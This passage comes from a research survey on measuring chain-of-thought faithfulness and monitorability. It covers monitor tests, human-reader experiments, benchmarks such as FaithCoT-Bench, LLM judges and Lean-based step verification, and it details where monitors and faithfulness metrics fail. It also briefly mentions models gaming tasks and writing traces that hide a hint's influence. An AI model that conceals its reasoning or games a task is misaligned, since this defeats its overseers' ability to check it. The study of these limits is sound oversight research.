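*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* cites Guan and colleagues' finding that longer chains of thought are generally more monitorable. DiffusionGemma, a model that writes text in blocks instead of one token at a time, wrote less reasoning than an ordinary Gemma model but was about as monitorable. It never misbehaved on the one public outcome-property dataset, so that test gave no result for it. Beam matched another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on the process tests and on one test of gaming a task.

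In experiments by Mayne and colleagues, long raw chains were less useful than short explanations for predicting answers. Monitoring and prediction differ enough to explain this result. A monitor looking for one behaviour needs only one revealing passage, which a longer trace is more likely to contain, while a predictor has to work out which of many considerations decided the answer.

A model's score also depends on the behaviour. In one of Hase and Potts's experiments, training raised the g-mean from 34% to 72% for hints that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints that argued against one. Improvements on planted hints also did not carry over to general questions about related cases. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) attributes such differences to whether the trace preserves the information that the monitoring task needs, in a form the monitor can use. A single figure for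 "monitorability" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the behaviour and the monitor.

Even a well-specified score doesn't show whether a monitor is good enough. Korbak and colleagues point out that frequent false alarms may be acceptable where the model can easily try again.

### What human readers gain

Most of these tests use language models as readers, but *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) used people. In a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses recorded in advance, 559 participants each solved ten logic problems in the style of the American law school admission test, with help from an AI system. One group saw only the system's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and the third saw a full trace before participants could reveal the answer.

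| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the system, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The researchers had predicted that either kind of trace would improve performance. Summaries made no significant difference, and people with full traces did worse. Both kinds of trace raised trust. All three groups overestimated their scores, and the group with full traces did so the most. People's estimates were barely related to their actual scores.

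The result for summaries is more reliable because that group and the answer-only group both used GPT-5. The full traces came from a different model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5's are hidden. The researchers chose problems on which each model got five out of ten right, but the traces still differed in style as well as length, and only the full-trace group had to press a button to see the answer. The lower score therefore can't be attributed to the full trace alone. About 35% of the full-trace group said they had used the system as their main source of answers, which is risky when half of the answers are wrong.

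This experiment measured how well people solved problems, whereas Hong and Roth tested how well people could predict a model's answers. They told participants to guess how a "robot" would answer a follow-up question, regardless of what they themselves believed. Participants guessed more accurately when they had an explanation. The two findings are compatible because an explanation can help a reader predict a model's answer without helping them judge whether it is right.

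People's impressions are a poor substitute for either test. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated DeepSeek-R1's traces lowest for predictability, comprehensibility and faithfulness, although training on those traces improved other models the most. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that confident wording cut readers' odds of noticing a reasoning error by about 39%, while hardly changing the trust they reported.

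## Tests of the metrics themselves

Many of the methods described so far produce a score, and different methods often give conflicting scores for the same model. To decide which metrics to trust, researchers need a meta-evaluation, which tests a metric on cases whose correct label is known or has been assigned independently. These labels are hard to get because nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly. Researchers have obtained them mainly by editing a model's knowledge so that one of two explanations must be false, and by asking experts to judge real traces.

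### Two models with different reasons for the same answer

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, a separate paper from their study of hints, edit the model's knowledge. They call their framework Causal Diagnosticity. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", it works as follows:

1. Edit one copy of a model so that it treats Rihanna as a researcher, and another so that it treats her as a lawyer. Both copies should now answer no, for different reasons.
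2. Write an explanation to match each edit, such as "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer".
3. Use the metric to score both explanations for the first copy. The researcher explanation should score higher, because the lawyer explanation relies on a fact that only the other copy was given.

The result is the metric's diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs

If a metric ranks 60 of 100 pairs correctly and ties on 20, its diagnosticity is (60 + 10) ÷ 100 = 0.70. Random scores would give 0.5.

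The Rihanna question comes from the fact-checking task. There are three others:

- **Analogy.** The model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ...". One copy can use the fact that both cities are capitals. The other has a different capital for France, so it can rely only on Paris being a French city.
- **Object counting.** The model counts the fruits among a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit. An edit that turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture leaves the answer at two.
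- **Multi-step reasoning.** The researchers change one fact in a chain of several without changing the answer. This task has only 200 questions.

The table gives diagnosticity first for Qwen2.5-7B and then for Gemma-2-9B. Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer. CC-SHAP compares the input words that mattered for the answer with those that mattered for the explanation.

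| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828, 0.893 | 0.561, 0.810 | 0.630, 0.843 | 0.682, 0.585 |
| Early answering | 0.756, 0.838 | 0.534, 0.859 | 0.566, 0.724 | 0.468, 0.435 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.534, 0.427 | 0.590, 0.639 | 0.614, 0.579 | 0.542, 0.402 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559, 0.598 | 0.318, 0.939 | 0.539, 0.506 | 0.442, 0.488 |
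| Paraphrasing | 0.556, 0.525 | 0.535, 0.430 | 0.425, 0.385 | 0.448, 0.525 |
| Simulatability | 0.501, 0.507 | 0.501, 0.501 | 0.499, 0.500 | 0.502, 0.512 |

The filler-tokens metric did best overall and was the only one significantly above chance on every task with both models. It measures how far the probability of the model's answer falls when dots replace the explanation. The more common yes/no version, which records only whether the answer changes, did no better than chance, scoring between 0.444 and 0.500 for Qwen on the four tasks. The good result for the probability version therefore doesn't support studies that only count changed answers.

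Simulatability probably failed because of the test's design, in which both explanations lead to the same answer and so help a reader predict it equally well. We can infer little from this about Mayne and colleagues' score, which depends on predicting the answer to a second question.

The labels are reliable only if the edits worked. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the other one. The models nearly always did on fact-checking, but did so less than half the time on the analogy task, perhaps because they had learned the real capitals too well. CC-SHAP's scores of 0.318 and 0.939 on that task are therefore hard to interpret.

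In the main experiments, the researchers made the edits by stating the new fact in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves. A metric could therefore do well just by responding to whether the explanation matches the prompt. Results were similar overall when the researchers edited the weights instead, except on fact-checking. They were also similar overall when the models wrote the explanations, but those explanations often didn't mention the edited fact, which makes it less certain which explanation is faithful.

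### Expert labels on real traces

Edited models allow clean comparisons, but the cases are artificial. *FaithCoT-Bench* (ICLR 2026) uses more than 1,000 real traces, which four models wrote in answer to questions on logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. Two specialists in language-model reasoning read each question, trace and answer, and judged whether the trace was faithful. They first worked separately, then discussed cases where they disagreed or were unsure, and finally checked each other's labels. They discarded any case they couldn't settle.

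The experts' final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. But they had already discussed the difficult cases, so the figure doesn't measure how often two experts would reach the same verdict independently.

The annotators looked for steps that justify an answer the model had already settled on, and for chains with gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps. The most common sign was a skipped step, at 24% of the signs recorded, followed by one-sided argument for the chosen option, at 20%. All these signs are features of the text. In one trace, a model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It explained that the word comes from Greek, then correctly concluded that "coma" didn't stand for anything. The annotators labelled the trace unfaithful for "overturning previous reasoning without giving any explanation". This may not be a reversal, since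 a word can come from Greek without being an abbreviation. If the model did change course at that point, the trace recorded the change accurately.

*FaithCoT-Bench* compares eleven methods for detecting unfaithful traces, including two simple baselines. It scores each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged traces that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful traces that the method flags. A language-model judge scored highest in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. The best judge reached 77.7 out of 100 on Llama 3.1's logic traces but only 41.6 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's algebra traces.

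Part of the judges' lead may come from the benchmark's judge prompt, which describes unfaithfulness in much the same terms as the annotators' guidelines. A judge that follows the prompt should therefore agree with the annotators more often than a metric based on deleting steps does. F1 scores are also hard to compare across subjects, because they depend on how common unfaithful traces are. Random guessing scored from 10.1 to 46.8.

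### What an AUROC measures

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) avoids that problem. The curve shows how many unfaithful traces a detector catches, and how many false alarms it raises, as its threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen unfaithful trace a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the detector tends to give faithful traces the higher suspicion scores.

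Suppose two unfaithful traces score 0.9 and 0.4, and three faithful ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The unfaithful trace scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Calculating AUROC requires no threshold for calling a trace unfaithful, which is why *BUMP* (2022), a test of metrics for whether summaries are faithful to their source, also uses it.

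Like AUROC, diagnosticity measures how often pairs are ranked correctly, but both explanations in a pair belong to the same question. AUROC usually compares traces from different questions, so a detector can score well by responding to differences other than faithfulness, such as how hard the question was or whether the model answered it correctly.

### Where metrics fail on wrong answers

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found this problem in the *FaithCoT-Bench* data. In the released version, 233 of the 340 traces labelled unfaithful have wrong answers (69%), compared with 281 of the 963 labelled faithful (29%). A rule that flags every wrong answer and ignores the reasoning therefore has an AUROC of 0.70. In a random pair of one unfaithful and one faithful trace, only the unfaithful trace has a wrong answer 0.69 × 0.71 = 0.49 of the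 time. The two tie, with both answers right or both wrong, 0.69 × 0.29 + 0.31 × 0.71 = 0.42 of the time. Counting each tie as half gives 0.49 + 0.42 ÷ 2 = 0.70.

None of the purpose-built metrics did better than that. Angdembay and colleagues then scored the traces with correct and wrong answers separately, so that correctness could no longer help:

| Signal | All traces | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
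|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Effect of removing steps, reversed | 0.651 | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| Change in answer probabilities between steps, reversed | 0.626 | 0.659 | 0.481 |
| Steps that earlier text does not support | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Language-model judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

Several signals were moderately useful on correct answers, although counting the steps worked about as well as checking whether earlier text supported them. None of the metrics was detectably better than chance on wrong answers, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect, since the confidence interval for step removal extends to 0.598. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, saw the question and the trace but not the correct answer. It also did worse on wrong answers but remained above chance. The metric results come from 633 traces by two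 small open models, and the judge's results come from all 1,303 labelled traces.

"Reversed" in the table means that the signal worked only when the researchers inverted it. The step-removal metric assumes that a trace is more faithful if deleting its steps changes the probability of the answer more. Scored on that assumption, its AUROC was 0.349, and 0.333 on correct answers. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model which has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so the deletion has little effect, but that it can't do this when the trace was built around an answer it couldn't otherwise reach. This fits the earlier evidence that an unchanged answer doesn't reliably show that the model ignored a step.

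They found the same reversal in traces where a hint had apparently changed a wrong answer to the correct one without being mentioned. The AUROC was 0.389 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.251 for Qwen2.5-7B. These results are weaker support than they look because the faithful traces in the comparison came from problems the models had solved without help, so deletions should have had little effect on them anyway. When the researchers reran Llama's hinted problems without the hint, the model solved 59% of them, so many of the changed answers may have been due to chance.

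The experiment also shows that easily made labelled cases can be poor substitutes for real ones. The researchers told seven models to justify a given answer, then trained probes to distinguish those traces from ordinary solutions. The probes worked in every model, but the Llama and Qwen probes showed no significant transfer to the annotated traces. Probes trained on Llama's hinted traces did transfer weakly to its annotated wrong answers, with an average AUROC of 0.616.

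#### The swapped label codes

*FaithCoT-Bench* gives each trace a code from 1 to 4 that combines its faithfulness with the correctness of its answer. When Angdembay and colleagues compared the codes with the stored answers, they found that the documentation had correctness reversed. It listed codes 1 and 2 as correct answers and codes 3 and 4 as wrong ones, but 679 of the 682 traces with code 3 had correct answers. Anyone who relied on the documentation would have concluded that the metrics worked on wrong answers and failed on correct ones. The maintainers corrected the documentation on 27 July 2026. The mistake was in the description, so it doesn't invalidate the labels or the benchmark's published results.

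Differences between versions of the data are a more serious concern. The benchmark's paper reports 185 unfaithful traces with correct answers out of 1,183 traces. The later release has 107 out of 1,303, so at least 78 traces must have left that category even though the dataset grew. The share of unfaithful traces with wrong answers is 52% in the paper and 69% in the release. The old labels are no longer public, so nobody can check whether they would give the same results for correct and wrong answers.

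### Consistency between outputs

Even a metric that agreed with the annotators might not measure what happens inside the model. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that existing tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests change some text and check whether the model's answers and explanations still fit together. A model could pass while producing its answers and its explanations by different internal processes, because the tests don't examine those processes.

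Their argument applies to planted hints and all four of Lanham and colleagues' tests. It also applies to tests that insert words into a question to see whether the explanation mentions them, tests that build a new question from the reasons given, and tests that compare how the answer and the explanation respond to changes in the input. Later behavioural methods, including the True Thinking Score and the prediction tests, are equally affected. Unlearning is less affected because it changes the model's weights, but researchers still judge the effect by the answer. The argument does not apply to probes and circuit tracing, which examine the internal computation directly.

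To show how much the tests differ, Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight of them, along with a new one, on 11 open models. On 100 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%. The results for GPT-2, a much weaker model, show one reason for such gaps:

| Test | GPT-2 explanations counted as faithful |
|---|---|
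| Planted hint | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | 100% |
| Early answering | 0% |
| Filler tokens | 0% |
| Adding mistakes | 0% |

GPT-2 hardly ever changed its answer, whatever the researchers did to the text. A stable answer passes the first two tests and fails the other three. All five results reflect the same insensitivity, and they don't show how GPT-2 reached its answers.

The new test, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values, which estimate how much each input word contributes to an output by removing words in many combinations. It computes one set of contributions for the answer and another for the explanation, then measures their similarity. If three words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation, the cosine similarity is (0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06) ÷ 0.46, or about 0.46, compared with 1 for identical contributions. Parcalabescu and Frank think this comes closer to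 the model's workings than comparing answers does, but say it too measures only self-consistency.

Their objection is strongest for explanatory faithfulness, which is about whether the text describes the process accurately. It is weaker for causal faithfulness. If changing a written number changes the answer in the expected way, the experiment has shown that the model used the number, even though nobody examined the model's internals. But the experiment can't show whether the rest of the trace describes the process correctly.

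### Training on one metric and testing on the others

If several metrics measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), using a method called FaithMATE. They had a model write several traces for each question, scored them with one metric, and trained the model either to imitate the best trace or to prefer it to the worst. They then measured the change on the other metrics. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. They left out hint tests because, as Young had shown, their results depend on the classifier.

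Training on Lanham and colleagues' tests improved scores on an unlearning metric based on FUR in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the unlearning metric improved scores on the text-based metrics, including CC-SHAP, in 47 of 55. Training on one of Lanham and colleagues' four tests improved scores on another in only 96 of 144 cases. After training on added mistakes, scores on paraphrasing got worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that these two tests conflict, because the added-mistakes test rewards a model for changing its answer, while the paraphrasing test rewards it for keeping the same answer.

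The metrics therefore have something in common, but it may not be faithfulness. The researchers read the traces and found that most of the shared improvement on the text-based metrics came from reasoning that better matched the final answer. A model can learn to write more coherent justifications without changing how it decides. Accuracy on one of the question sets also rose by 6 to 8 percentage points on average, so some of the improvement may reflect a better understanding of the questions. The average gains were also small, at 0.013 for imitation and 0.020 for preference training, on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1. Sun and colleagues don't claim to have validated any of the metrics.

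### Language models as judges

Judges did best against expert labels, but that doesn't show how well they find particular faults. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested this with 450 competition mathematics solutions in which people had marked every step as correct. A language model replaced one step in each solution with a plausible but illogical version. Three judges, all models from 2025, then assessed that step on its own and tried to find the faulty step in the whole solution.

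| Judge | Single step: faults caught | Single step: false alarms | Whole solution: right step found | Whole solution: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most faults in single steps, but it also rejected almost three in ten correct steps. The judges did much worse with whole solutions. Even o4-mini reported an error in 40% of the solutions that had none. A study that counts only the faults a judge catches would miss these false alarms.

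The judges were also poor at noticing gaps. Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution and asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4, on the scale that Emmons and colleagues use for coverage. The average scores were between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.2 when it could see the original solution and the deleted steps. This reference score is also a model's opinion, but the difference suggests that high coverage ratings often reflect smooth writing.

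*C2-Faith* calls these properties faithfulness, but they are closer to validity and completeness. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) defines faithfulness similarly and uses OpenAI's o3 to judge whether a trace coherently supports its answer. The evidence that o3's verdicts are reliable is their agreement with other models' verdicts on 16 outputs, with kappas of 0.752 and 0.649. The sample is very small, and agreement between judges can't reveal a mistake that they all make.

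### What agreement and expert labels can establish

Two metrics that agree are measuring some common property, which could be faithfulness, the correctness of the answer, the coherence of the text or how readily the model changes its answers in general. Agreement is stronger evidence that they measure faithfulness if the metrics have different weaknesses, as trace editing and unlearning do, and if they still agree when compared only on equally hard questions that the model answered correctly. Two metrics can also disagree without either being wrong, because one may measure explanatory faithfulness and the other causal faithfulness.

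Expert labels can test whether a detector finds faults that a careful reader would notice. They are much weaker evidence about how the model reached its answer, because the annotators had only the text. In one of Angdembay and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.1 answers an algebra problem incorrectly, then receives a hint and writes a sound derivation of the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. A reader who saw only the second trace would have no reason to call it unfaithful. *RFEval* (2026) argues more broadly that no metric can perfectly separate faithful reasoning from later justification.

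On Llama's wrong answers, where the metrics failed, Angdembay and colleagues predicted the annotators' labels with an AUROC of 0.67 by training a probe on the model's activations. But those activations came from running the model on its finished trace, as in Li and colleagues' probe experiment, so the probe may have detected the same features of the writing that the annotators noticed, rather than the internal process that produced the trace.

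Labels based on a known change to the model or its input are better evidence about the process, though only for the factor that the researchers changed. *SIFT* (2026) uses such changes in a stricter test for detectors. A detector's verdict should stay the same when a change leaves the trace's faithfulness intact, and should switch when a change makes a faithful trace unfaithful or the reverse. A metric that mainly responds to wording or to correct answers would probably fail one half of that test. Researchers must still establish independently how each change affected the trace's faithfulness, which is easier for a planted fact than for a trace from ordinary use.

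## Traces that can be checked step by step

A reader usually can't tell whether a model relied on a particular step, but can often tell whether the step is correct, because that depends only on the problem and the earlier steps. A program can check the steps if the trace is in a suitable notation. This measures validity, not faithfulness, and its reliability depends largely on how the trace is written.

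### From prose to proofs

Most chains of thought are free text, so a person or another language model has to judge each step. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), for example, uses a rubric that rates each trace from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality. A trace gets 5 for factuality if all its statements are accurate and grounded in the problem, 4 if it has minor errors and 1 if it has major ones. Two judges can disagree about which errors are minor. Nwadike and colleagues accept rubrics only as a fallback where no mechanical check exists, and treat the results as weaker evidence.

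A trace written as a program leaves less to judgement because a computer can run it. Running it tests the calculation but not whether it fits the problem. Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 5 pencils. The program `print(3 * 12 + 5)` runs without error and prints 41, but the shop has 31 pencils left.

Semi-structured traces are more formal than prose but less formal than proofs. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (Leng, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), each step looks like a line of Python, with a name from a fixed list, its inputs and its output. The inputs and outputs can be any text, and the line doesn't have to be runnable. A program can therefore check the structure of the reasoning, such as whether a required step is missing, but it often can't check whether a step's output follows from its inputs.

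In a proof language, a program can check that too. The language that recurs in this research is Lean, which its chief architect describes in *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) as both a programming language and a proof assistant, with a small trusted kernel. The kernel makes the final check, and its small size matters because a mistake elsewhere in the software can't make it accept a false proof.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, use a short deduction that shows the difference between the formats. In ordinary words, it says that if a is greater than b, and b is greater than c, then a is greater than c. A semi-structured version might be:

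```
combine_inequalities("a > b", "b > c") -> "a > c"
```

In Lean, the deduction and a proof of it take two lines:

```
theorem order (a b c : ℝ) (h1 : a > b) (h2 : b > c) : a > c :=
  lt_trans h2 h1
```

The first line, the statement, introduces three real numbers, names the two assumptions h1 and h2, and gives the conclusion after the last single colon. The second line, the proof, applies `lt_trans`, a theorem in Lean's library that if x < y and y < z, then x < z. Lean treats h2 as c < b and h1 as b < a, so `lt_trans` gives c < a. This is the same as a > c, and Lean accepts the proof.

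If someone changes the conclusion to c > a, Lean rejects the proof because the second line still proves c < a. The rejection shows only that this proof fails. To show that the new statement is false, a person or program has to prove its negation, for instance with a = 3, b = 2 and c = 1, which satisfy both assumptions but not c > a.

### Two rates for checked steps

Nwadike and colleagues propose two ways to turn the results of such checks into a score. The step validity rate, or SVR, is the average share of steps that pass. The verified solution rate, or VSR, is the share of traces in which every step passes:

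SVR = (1 ÷ N) × Σⱼ [ (1 ÷ Tⱼ) × Σₜ vⱼ,ₜ ]

VSR = (1 ÷ N) × Σⱼ Πₜ vⱼ,ₜ

N is the number of traces and Tⱼ is the number of steps in trace j. vⱼ,ₜ is 1 if step t of trace j passes and 0 if it fails. Π means the values are multiplied together, so a single failed step makes the product 0.

Suppose one trace passes 4 of 4 steps and another passes 4 of 5:

SVR = (4/4 + 4/5) ÷ 2 = (1 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.9

VSR = (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5

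The gap between SVR and VSR grows as traces get longer. If every step has a 98% chance of passing, independently of the others, the expected SVR is 0.98 at any length, but the expected VSR falls from about 0.90 for traces of 5 steps to about 0.36 for traces of 50. A model can therefore have a high SVR even when most of its long proofs contain a mistake.

The SVR also depends on how the evaluator divides the text into steps. If each of the four correct steps in the five-step trace is split into two, 8 of 9 steps pass and the score rises from 0.80 to 0.89, although the reasoning hasn't changed. The VSR stays at 0 because the wrong step still fails.

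Verifier errors affect the VSR more. In Mittal and Arike's tests, o4-mini rejected 10.4% of correct single steps. If those errors were independent, a correct ten-step trace would pass about a third of the time. The VSR is therefore most useful with a mechanical checker. If a judge model is used instead, its error rates should be reported with the VSR.

### What a step can get wrong

Researchers don't agree on what a passing step has to do. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of the field, sort the existing criteria into four groups. The pencil problem can illustrate each of them:

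- **Factuality.** The step agrees with the question and any supplied evidence. "The shop has 4 boxes" fails.
- **Validity.** The step contains no error of logic or calculation. "3 × 12 = 34" fails.
- **Coherence.** The earlier steps have prepared the reader for this one. A trace that opens with "36 − 5 = 31" fails, because it hasn't said where 36 comes from.
- **Utility.** The step helps to reach the correct answer. "12 is an even number" is true but useless here.

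A step can fail one or several of these four criteria. The step "36 − 5 = 31" is valid even though the trace skipped the multiplication, because 36 follows from the question. Coherence is the most subjective of the four. Lee and Hockenmaier mention a trivial step (that a part of something is present in that thing) which one research group labelled necessary and another did not.

Validity has two common definitions. In factual and common-sense reasoning, a step is usually valid if the earlier steps entail it, while in mathematics it usually has to be correct. The two definitions can give different results after a mistake. If a trace contains "3 × 12 = 34" and then "34 − 5 = 29", the subtraction follows from the earlier line, but 29 is not the number of pencils left. A published SVR is hard to interpret if readers aren't told which definition the verifier used.

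#### Datasets with labelled steps

Researchers need traces with known mistakes to train or test a verifier. PRM800K is a large set of labels that mark whether individual steps are correct in solutions to problems from MATH, a dataset of competition math problems. Researchers use such labels to train process reward models, which give each step a numerical score. Other process reward models learn from estimates of how likely the model is to reach the right answer from a given step. Those estimates need no human labels, but they measure how useful a step is, so a wrong step that tends to lead to a right answer can score well.

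ProcessBench contains 3,400 reasoning traces written by Qwen and Llama models for mathematics problems, from grade-school to olympiad level. Human experts checked every trace for mistakes and found none in 1,179. Lee and Hockenmaier cite its finding that up to 51.8% of the traces that reached a correct answer on Omni-MATH, the olympiad-level part, were invalid.

ProofWriter and P-FOLIO contain logic problems with derivations, and people wrote the ones in P-FOLIO. Nwadike and colleagues consider such datasets especially suitable for measuring the two rates, because the derivation is part of the required output. A checker should still test the inferences. If it only compares the model's steps with the stored derivation, it will reject correct proofs that use different steps.

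### Auditing semi-structured traces

Leng and colleagues wanted to know whether a model follows a prescribed procedure, as a doctor or an exam marker must. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write semi-structured traces, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and the correct format. In their main test, the model does medical calculations based on a patient's notes. Some calculations use a formula, and others add up points from a list of rules.

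An audit is a small program that searches the trace for a particular fault. One audit counts the rules that the model listed in its first step, then counts the steps that evaluate a rule. If the numbers differ, the model has probably skipped a rule. The researchers wrote these audits by hand after studying training examples, then compared accuracy for the traces that failed and passed each one:

| Task | What the audit checks | Traces that fail | Accuracy if failed | Accuracy if passed |
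|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | One evaluation step for each rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules | Points added up correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Formulas | Result formatted properly | 22.0% | 77% | 86% |
| Formulas | Arithmetic exactly right | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

Traces that failed either audit in the rules task were much more likely to end in a wrong answer. Almost half of the traces failed the arithmetic audit for formulas, but failing it made no difference to accuracy. This is probably due to rounding, since the benchmark accepts answers within a tolerance, while the audit requires the two sides of a calculation to be exactly equal. A verifier can therefore be correct by its own standard and still report faults that don't matter to the user.

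The results for rules don't prove that skipping a rule caused the wrong answers, because complicated patient notes or longer lists of rules could make both skipped steps and wrong answers more likely. Accuracy was below 50% even for traces that passed, so many mistakes involved things these audits didn't examine, such as the value the model took from the notes.

Leng and colleagues also tried an audit that doesn't have to be written by hand. It uses only the sequence of step names to estimate how typical a trace is for the task. With one version, the least typical third of the traces for formulas were 72% accurate, compared with 97% for the most typical third. But when the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 3.5 to write such traces for the rules task, the most typical third were less accurate than the least typical third, although the difference was not statistically significant. If a model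 often makes the same mistake, that mistake will appear in typical traces, so this audit can help choose which traces to inspect but can't replace checking the steps.

The structured format itself did not lower the model's overall accuracy. The model averaged 59.9% across ten benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for a similarly trained model that wrote ordinary chains of thought.

### A proof audit of a model trained only on answers

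Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, checked how valid a model's steps were after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. They generated logic problems from templates, so that a program could work out everything that follows from the facts. One of their simpler illustrations, slightly shortened, runs as follows:

1. Alice has fur and is a vertebrate.
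2. If Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal.
3. If anyone is a mammal, then they are not a bird.

The model has to choose which of four statements follows from the facts. In this case, the answer is that Alice is not a bird. The real problems use random five-letter strings in place of words such as "mammal", so the model can't rely on what it knows about animals. They also need longer proofs, up to eight levels deep in the version the researchers audited.

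After training Qwen3-4B on these problems, they ran it four times on each of 500 new ones. It chose the correct answer in 1,768 of the 2,000 runs, and they audited only those. A program extracted every plain claim of the form "Alice is X" or "Alice is not X", leaving out suppositions, and a theorem prover checked whether the facts entailed it. They applied the same audit to a copy of the model that they had trained to imitate correct proofs:

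| | Trained only on answers | Trained on proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct runs audited | 1,768 | 1,941 |
| Claims per run | 50.5 | 6.6 |
| Claims that the facts entail | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| Runs that explicitly derive the answer | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Runs whose earlier claims support the answer | 89.4% | 97.7% |

The model trained only on answers had already made claims that entailed its answer in 89.4% of its correct runs. At most 10.6% of its correct answers were therefore unsupported. The true share may be lower, because some of the remaining runs may have ruled out the three other options, which is a sound argument when exactly one is right, and others may have skipped a step that a reader could fill in.

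The 94.6% looks less reassuring given how long the traces are. If false claims were spread evenly and independently over the runs, only about 6% of runs would contain none. False claims probably cluster in certain runs, so the real share is likely higher, but Wang and colleagues do not report it. The audit also tests whether each claim is true given the facts, not whether the model derived it from its earlier claims, so a true claim stated without any argument still counts as a success.

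In this experiment, training on valid proofs made the model's traces shorter, cleaner and more valid, but it didn't improve the model's general reasoning. The model's average on eight other benchmarks fell from 49.4% to 24.1%, while training on answers raised the average to 55.7%.

Wang and colleagues call this a proof-faithfulness audit, but it tests only whether the steps are valid, because they didn't change any steps to see whether the answer changed. The results are evidence against the idea that training on answers alone must produce meaningless traces, at least for a small model on artificial logic problems. The researchers didn't audit the model before this training, so we can't tell whether the training made its steps more or less valid.

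### Translating ordinary reasoning into Lean

Wang and colleagues could check prose with a theorem prover because their problems used a few fixed sentence patterns. Checking ordinary mathematical prose requires autoformalisation, in which a model translates each step into a formal language. A checker can then test the translation, but the result applies to the original step only if the two have the same meaning.

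Cornish and colleagues published a test of this in August 2026. They call a translation faithful if it preserves the meaning of the original sentence, which is different from a trace being faithful to a model's process. They divided the 1,179 error-free chains from ProcessBench into 12,784 checkable steps, each with the earlier steps it depends on. GPT-5.2 then rewrote every step to make it false while changing as little as possible. Eight systems translated both versions of each step, and a separate model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, tried to prove or refute each translation in Lean.

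A good translator should turn a correct step into a true statement and a false step into a false one. The test detects three kinds of failure:

- error induction, where a correct step becomes a false statement
- silent correction, where a false step becomes a true statement
- no usable translation

In one published example, a step starts from 3ˣ = 5 and arrives at 45, which is changed to 51 in the altered version. An autoformaliser called Kimina correctly treated x as a real number when it translated the original step, but as a natural number when it translated the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an assumption that can't be true, so Lean could accept a proof of the false step.

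Such errors can badly distort the two rates. Suppose ten traces have ten steps each, with one wrong step in every trace. The true SVR is 0.90 and the true VSR is 0. If the translator silently corrects four of the wrong steps and translates everything else correctly, the measured SVR rises to 0.94 and the measured VSR to 0.40, because four faulty traces now pass the formal check.

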